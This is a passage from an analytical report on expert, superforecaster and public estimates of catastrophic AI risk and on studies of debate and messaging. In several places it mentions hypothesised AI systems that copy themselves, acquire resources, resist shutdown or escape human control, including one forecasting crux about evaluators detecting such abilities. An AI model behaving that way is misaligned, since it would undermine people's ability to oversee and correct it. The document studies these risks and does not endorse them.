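FRI accepted a different criticism. It had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But as the writer titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, FRI had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" when they looked back in 2030. A panellist who is certain that progress will be borderline and will split the panel in half would answer 50%, without expressing any doubt about what will happen. Another might see a 30% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that nobody will. His best guess at the vote would be 0%, although his probability of rapid progress is 30%. FRI changed the wording of its report in late 2025, and its *Introducing LEAP* records a matching correction to the public announcement.

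The mistake matters for catastrophic risk because getting a single figure from the table above requires deciding how likely each scenario is. If the risk under moderate progress falls between the risks in the other two scenarios, the median expert's overall estimate for 2100 could be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

A median also does not show how much the experts differ. Across LEAP's early questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, in 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance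 at about 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI had compared experts with superforecasters before, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, FRI gave them incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

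The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For a catastrophe from any cause, Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gives figures of 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Subtracting the AI figures leaves about 8% and 7%. This is a crude calculation, since medians don't generally add up and a catastrophe can have several causes, but it suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about AI.

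Experts put the probability of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Later in the interview, Karger gives these numbers as the estimates for AI alone, but those were about 3% for experts (the figure that Saeri and colleagues cite) and about 0.4% for superforecasters.

Karger acknowledges not knowing which group is closer to the truth. The superforecasters may know too little about AI, or the experts may exaggerate the dangers of the subject they study. Later debates between worried and sceptical forecasters hardly narrowed the gap.

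Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert in 2026 gave a lower estimate (10%) than the tournament's 12%. The two panels have different members, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### How the answer format changes the answer

Karger also warns that researchers don't know how to obtain reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. In FRI's follow-up work with the public, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When FRI asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and showed examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

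FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the result can't show which mattered more. Respondents who must type a whole-number percentage can't choose anything between 0% and 1%, and they may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can imagine it". The lightning example shows people what small probabilities look like, but may also pull their answers towards tiny numbers. Many respondents probably had no number in mind before the question.

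Similar influences might affect experts. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. An unsure participant could easily have started from that figure.

When a survey question doesn't ask for a number, the results can't be converted into a probability and compared with an expert's. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (October 2025) reported that 25% of Australians thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. A person who put the chance at one in a million could truthfully agree that there is a risk. In an earlier survey, *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, about a third of Australians thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least "moderately likely".

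These problems affect LEAP's question about a 50-death event much less. All three groups answered the same question, and the format matters less for probabilities of 35% or 70% than for tiny ones, where an answer can be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still look small. The finding that the public gave lower odds than experts is therefore fairly trustworthy for an event of that size, but it is weak evidence about how their estimates compare for extinction.

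### Published AI researchers

LEAP's panellists and the tournament's experts agreed to make many forecasts. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts instead surveyed large numbers of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026.

One survey question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023 the researchers' median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. The question had no deadline. It also covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so the 10% median is not an estimate of the chance of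 extinction alone.

The median doubled, but opinion probably shifted much less. Most people give round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median tends to jump from one to the next. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

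In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that half of the researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair description of the numbers, although at least three-quarters of respondents gave at least a 1% chance to one of the worst outcomes imaginable.

Wording also affects researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities. In the 2024 round, they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the same chance of automating every *occupation* at 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. Researchers who picture such different dates may also picture very different catastrophes.

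AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about AI's potential. The survey also probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Some of these staff are far more worried than the median researcher. According to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, which relays a Bloomberg article, the head of a safety team at Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

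Self-selection can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event on the subject at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, but the figure was probably high mainly because worried people were more likely to come.

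### Specialists in AI risk

The Delphi study of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues produced much higher figures for a much shorter period. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel's mean estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the concentration of power. LEAP's median expert gave 0.08% or 1% for a catastrophe by 2030, depending on the scenario.

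The thresholds explain much of this difference. Saeri and colleagues counted a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe, while LEAP's definition required more than 800 million deaths. But the thresholds may not explain all of it. LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is easier to satisfy than the top level of the Delphi scale, because any AI-driven event that kills a million people also kills 50. Even so, LEAP's experts put the chance of the easier event at only about 16% by 2031, which is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

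The Delphi panel could also count harms that LEAP's question leaves out, such as the collapse of democratic institutions and losses that build up over several years rather than from one event. The panellists had volunteered and rated only risks in their own specialities, which may have raised the figures. Some risks had as few as 34 raters.

The answer format may have pushed the numbers up too. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among categories, as the panel did, drift towards equal shares. An expert who had no idea and split the 100 points equally over the five levels of harm would have put 20% on catastrophe. The panel didn't just do that, since its average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 out of 5 and an equal split would give 3. But even a slight drift towards equal shares would greatly inflate a figure that might otherwise have been 1% or 2%.

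The University of Queensland (2026) reported in a press summary that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. This understates the panel's estimates, because the chance of any catastrophe is at least as high as that of the likeliest one, which the panel put at 21.5%. But readers who don't know that a financial loss can count as a catastrophe may imagine something far worse than many panellists did.

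The panel thought precautions would help a great deal. When it assumed that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, its estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. Its estimate for reckless competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

The main estimates in the table below measure different things. All are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean.

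| Study and year of answers | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Experts 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| Tournament, 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters about 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | AI researchers 10% |
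| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | AI risk specialists 21.5% (dangerous capabilities only) |

### Does learning about AI safety make experts worry?

Field studied how experts' knowledge and beliefs might explain their disagreements, and found two clusters of opinion. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that people could always turn it off and that the risks were overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control and develop a drive to preserve itself.

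The second group knew more about the safety literature. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents who knew more about "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

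The relationship is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation).

Much of this weak correlation could come from the few safety researchers in the sample. They made up 9% of respondents, and their average agreement that the risks were overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and answers had a typical spread, the correlation would be about −0.19 even with no link between familiarity and views within either group. Safety researchers know the literature through their work, and many chose that work because they were already worried about the risks.

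Field's survey also included an experiment, which gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings included an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the different readings had similar effects.

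This counts against the idea that a short explanation will change experts' minds. It is weaker evidence about deeper study, because a five-minute excerpt can't replace months of reading. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing the idea behind it. Fifty-one percent of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to the meaning of "instrumental convergence", a term most of them barely knew. Some researchers had evidently come across the idea elsewhere or worked it out themselves.

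The survey therefore can't show whether reading the literature causes concern, concern leads people to the literature, or both. A better test would be to offer a long course on AI safety to researchers who had expressed no interest in it, enroll a random half of those who volunteer, and compare the two halves a year later.

### Estimated chance and greatest worry

About half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, but only about 3% in the UCL survey named existential risk as their biggest worry. Both teams surveyed authors of AI papers in 2024. The results are compatible because the first question asked how likely a disaster is, while the second asked what worries researchers most.

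A question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries, and low percentages are normal when people have many dangers to choose from. When the experts on the Delphi panel each chose their top three concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

A probability estimate doesn't show what the person giving it assumes other people will do. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. LEAP's answers support this. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists also thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill 10% of humanity. Their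 low estimates would no longer apply if governments took them as proof that restrictions were unnecessary and so did not act.

A probability estimate also does not show which policy someone wants. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Like the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, these researchers may have had very different probabilities in mind.

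### How much risk Australians will accept

Few surveys ask the public how much risk it would tolerate. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland and a co-author of the Delphi study, reports on one that did. In that survey, 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of flying at one death per 30 million flights, or about 150 deaths a year. He says AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than that by forecasters' estimates, and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

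The aviation figures are consistent with each other, since 150 deaths a year at one death per 30 million journeys implies 4.5 billion passenger journeys a year, which is close to the actual number. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year from AI. Noetel compares this to five large airliners crashing every day.

Noetel's article doesn't show how he reached 4,000, but the tournament's estimates give a similar figure. Superforecasters gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would kill all 8 billion people by 2100, or 32 million expected deaths. They gave a further 1.6% chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 800 million, which adds about 13 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times the annual number of aviation deaths. The same calculation with the experts' estimates, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe overall, gives about 28,000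 times. Noetel attributes the whole range from 2% to 12% to people with proven forecasting records, but the 12% came from the experts.

The multiplication is correct, but the ratio depends on comparing deaths per year. By the superforecasters' figures, a person has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying from AI each year, which is about 2,200 times the risk of a single flight. A day of exposure to AI would be about six times as risky as a flight, and exposure until 2100 would be 168,000 times as risky. None of these comparisons is obviously right, because exposure to AI has no natural unit comparable to a single flight.

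The image of daily crashes is also misleading. Airlines' 150 deaths a year come from accident records, while AI's 600,000 are an average over possible futures. On the superforecasters' estimates, no catastrophe happens by 2100 in about 98% of those futures. Tom would treat the two cases alike because he compares expected deaths, but most people would probably notice the difference between a disaster that happens every day and one that may never happen.

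The ratio is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it. If we use the public's 5% estimate of extinction from FRI's follow-up work and attribute all of that risk to AI, AI is about 36,000 times as deadly as aviation. The same public also gave an answer of 1 in 15 million, which implies an expected toll of about seven deaths a year and would make AI about 20 times safer than flying.

Some of the 94% may also have wanted inspections and crash investigations like those for aircraft, rather than a particular death rate. More specific questions in the same survey better show what Australians would accept. Half would not take even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. If the other half would take it, at least 44% of the sample must have both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. Some may not have noticed the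 conflict, but others may set a strict limit for ordinary products and a looser one when the benefits are very large.

In the survey, 80% of respondents supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if the delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of even 50 years. These answers depend on the 5% figure that the researchers supplied, though not on the comparison with aviation. People who thought the real risk was 1 in 15 million might see no reason to wait.

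## What debate, warnings and experiments change

Surveys of what people think about AI risk don't show what would change their minds, so researchers have had people with opposing views debate for weeks, shown people alarming headlines, and questioned an audience before and after a talk.

### Eight weeks of debate

In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters barely changed one another's minds. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't argued for long enough or with the right people. FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what evidence would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

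The team recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, some recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The team defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

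Participants made forecasts, debated on an online forum and had a call every two weeks with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median changed by a fifth of its starting value, and the groups ended about 20 percentage points apart.

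Even this small change may not have come from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because most of the field's leading figures had signed a public statement about the risk. A warning can therefore make an expert less worried if the expert expects people to act on it.

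Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for eight weeks without debating, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of events. FRI also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and experts with less settled views might have changed their estimates more.

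### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The groups might have misunderstood each other, disagreed about what would happen by 2030, disagreed about what would happen in the long run, or held different worldviews.

Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. After the project, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group wrote. The sceptics argued that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that most arguments for the danger are theoretical. The concerned group argued that AI is progressing quickly, that nobody knows how to make advanced systems follow human intentions, and that competition encourages developers to be careless.

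The research team itself judged how well these summaries matched. A stricter test would have mixed real arguments with opponents' versions and asked participants to tell them apart. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point moderate, which seems right.

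The sceptics were still sceptical after reading a series of essays on AI safety and questioning specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptical experts would worry if they knew the literature. But FRI had picked these sceptics partly because they already gave good reasons for their low estimates, so AI researchers who have never considered the question might respond differently.

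### What a crux is

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. FRI asked for quick forecasts on 33 and longer ones on four. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then calculated how likely each participant should consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

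One of the report's examples is a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She identifies an event that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out at her current one:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A person's possible future estimates of catastrophic AI risk have to average out to her current estimate. If she expected to be more worried in 2030 on average, she would already have a reason to be more worried today.

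One of the real questions was very similar to the example but specified the event. It asked whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates of the danger had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would have lowered her own estimate of the danger to 6% if it happened.

A crux like this could lower her estimate from 25% to 6.2%, but four times out of five it would change her estimate by less than five points. The team compared each question with an oracle that could reveal whether the catastrophe would happen. The crux in the example is worth about 5% as much as the oracle, which was typical of a concerned participant's best question. A typical sceptic's best question was worth about 10%.

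### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The most useful question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or another organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

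The report works through the answers of two participants under the pseudonyms Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned.

| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which the team combined into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an average of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35%.

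If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen in percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, because several more years without these signs would reassure Yael. Neither result would bring them to a shared estimate midway between their current ones.

Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding from METR, but thought such a finding very unlikely.

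The 5% figure applies to one question, not to everything people will learn by 2030. FRI didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises together, and it may have missed better questions. Even so, people will still have a lot to disagree about in 2030, because the deadline for the catastrophe is 70 years later.

Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean. FRI asked them to imagine that the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some argued that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

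All these figures come from people predicting their own reactions, which is difficult. One question involved two separate disasters in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% in the longer version of the exercise, which was below the group's starting point. Perhaps some participants decided on reflection that the disasters would frighten governments into acting, but such a large change is a reason not to rely heavily on any one conditional forecast.

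### Whose change of mind would matter

Of the questions due for an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would have raised their own estimate to 1% if superforecasters' median estimate of extinction had reached 5%. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates if those researchers had become much less worried.

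This makes the alignment researchers' opinions a *divergent* crux, one that should push the groups further apart on average. Participants thought the researchers would probably stay worried. If so, the concerned group would become a little more worried and most sceptics would ignore this. The team calculated that this would increase disagreement by about 10% for a typical pair.

Securitisation theory also predicts that a speaker's standing will depend on the audience, but Rosenberg and colleagues offer another explanation. They suspect that participants would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and that they weren't mainly trying to conform.

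### Agreement over a thousand years

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about how quickly this would give AI power over the world. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics argued that robots would develop more slowly than software, that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, and that some important tasks would still need people.

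FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

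The last row isn't the sum of the others because medians can't simply be added. The groups' estimates are closer in this row because it counts more kinds of harm over a longer period. Counting more kinds of harm makes the sceptics' estimate for this century much larger. The concerned group's final estimate of existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the wider set of outcomes before 2100 is less than five times theirs. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 20 to 27. It shrinks to 10 only when the period is extended to a thousand years, because the sceptics expected most of the harm to come after 2100.

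Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023, and participants stressed how uncertain they were. They may have agreed partly because people tend to avoid extreme answers about a period they know very little about. But the sceptics didn't think AI was safe. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Amira, who judged AI by a fixed limit on the risk she would accept, would say the same. People this far apart on probability could still agree on policy, although one participant's comment doesn't show how many of the sceptics would.

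### Different starting points

The remaining explanation is that the groups approached the future differently. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many logical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously.

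The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the team inferred people's worldviews from what they wrote about AI. A person who expects AI to resemble earlier technologies will naturally mention slow change, so the inferred worldview may just restate the disagreement. The 2022 tournament is a partial check. Experts there gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear and biological ones, which suggests a general difference in outlook. But the difference was much greater for AI, so general outlook can't explain the whole gap on AI.

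### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

The sceptics and the concerned group were arguing about how large the risk is, but people also disagree about whether to discuss catastrophe so much. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, describes a *Nature* editorial that criticised "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for discussion of the risks AI poses today. Such critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems like bias and misinformation.

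*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

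The warnings about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing, that rise could easily have been chance.

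The clearest effect was on a rather vague question, which asked how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could give a higher answer because they now thought a catastrophe was possible, without thinking it any more likely. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

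The results for immediate harms were mixed:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on views of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for multiple tests, only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant, and it goes against the idea of distraction. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the critics, and it just missed the usual threshold. The third experiment didn't reproduce that fall, and its figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale would be unlikely in its sample. The results might differ because the earlier experiment included Britons and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind rather than all of them, or the fall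 might have been a fluke.

The article's title slightly overstates these results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

Critics may still be right that discussion of extinction draws political attention away from present harms. A person can rate both problems as serious, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space. If ministers spend a summit discussing extinction, they may have less time for rules on biased hiring software, even though voters care about both. To test this, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and news coverage rather than individual opinions.

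### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how audience members' opinions changed after an event of about an hour at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that AI threatens humanity with extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed his argument with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience.

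About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same band both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

People who said they had known only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Perhaps the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the experts had already taken them into account. That would fit the adversarial collaboration, in which well-informed people argued for two months and hardly changed their estimates.

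The event had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Some people may have felt they should give a higher answer after a persuasive talk, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate its effect. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people strongly affected by the talk might have decided in hindsight they had known very little.

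The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and they acknowledge most of these limits. The study suggests that an hour with a skilled advocate can change the minds of interested newcomers, at least immediately afterward, but it can't show whether the same talk would persuade people who wouldn't have chosen to attend.

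### Extinction or jobs and children?

Campaigners who want stricter rules for AI also disagree about which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't mobilised the public and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's everyday lives. The authors aren't neutral, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to identify the groups most likely to respond to messages about AI risk and take action. But they also want to reduce catastrophic risk, so they have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

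The paper gives three psychological reasons. People avoid thoughts of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot, but has no experience of anything like an AI takeover. The paper also notes that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement, whereas searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

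To test their argument, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, covering six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

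This method is good at ranking messages but can't measure how well any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would persuade 28. The jobs message could easily win most of the comparisons, just as it would if the extinction message persuaded only two. The study recorded which messages people found compelling, not what anyone did, although Trippenbach and colleagues describe the results as showing what would mobilise people. Their own focus groups give some reason for caution about that claim, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw the problem as political.

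Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the average for the whole theme. A single line about an AI therapist greatly lowered the average for mental health. Existential risk did poorly enough across the population that unlucky wording probably doesn't fully explain the result, but other messages about it might do better.

The explanation based on fear of death is the least convincing part of the paper's argument. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The stories about chatbots and suicide that drew so much attention were about death too. The paper suggests that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion because many viewers remembered the Second World War. If so, the effect of a warning depends on whether people can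 connect the danger to something they know, rather than on whether it reminds them that they will die.

A campaign about jobs might also lead voters who fear unemployment to ask for retraining schemes or limits on automation, neither of which would stop an AI system from escaping human control. In securitisation theory's terms, such a campaign replaces humanity with workers or children as the thing under threat, and people who agree to protect workers or children haven't necessarily agreed to protect humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that making AI a bigger political issue will also help bring about rules on the gravest risks. That is possible, but the message test doesn't provide evidence for it.

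### Experiments on accepting a threat

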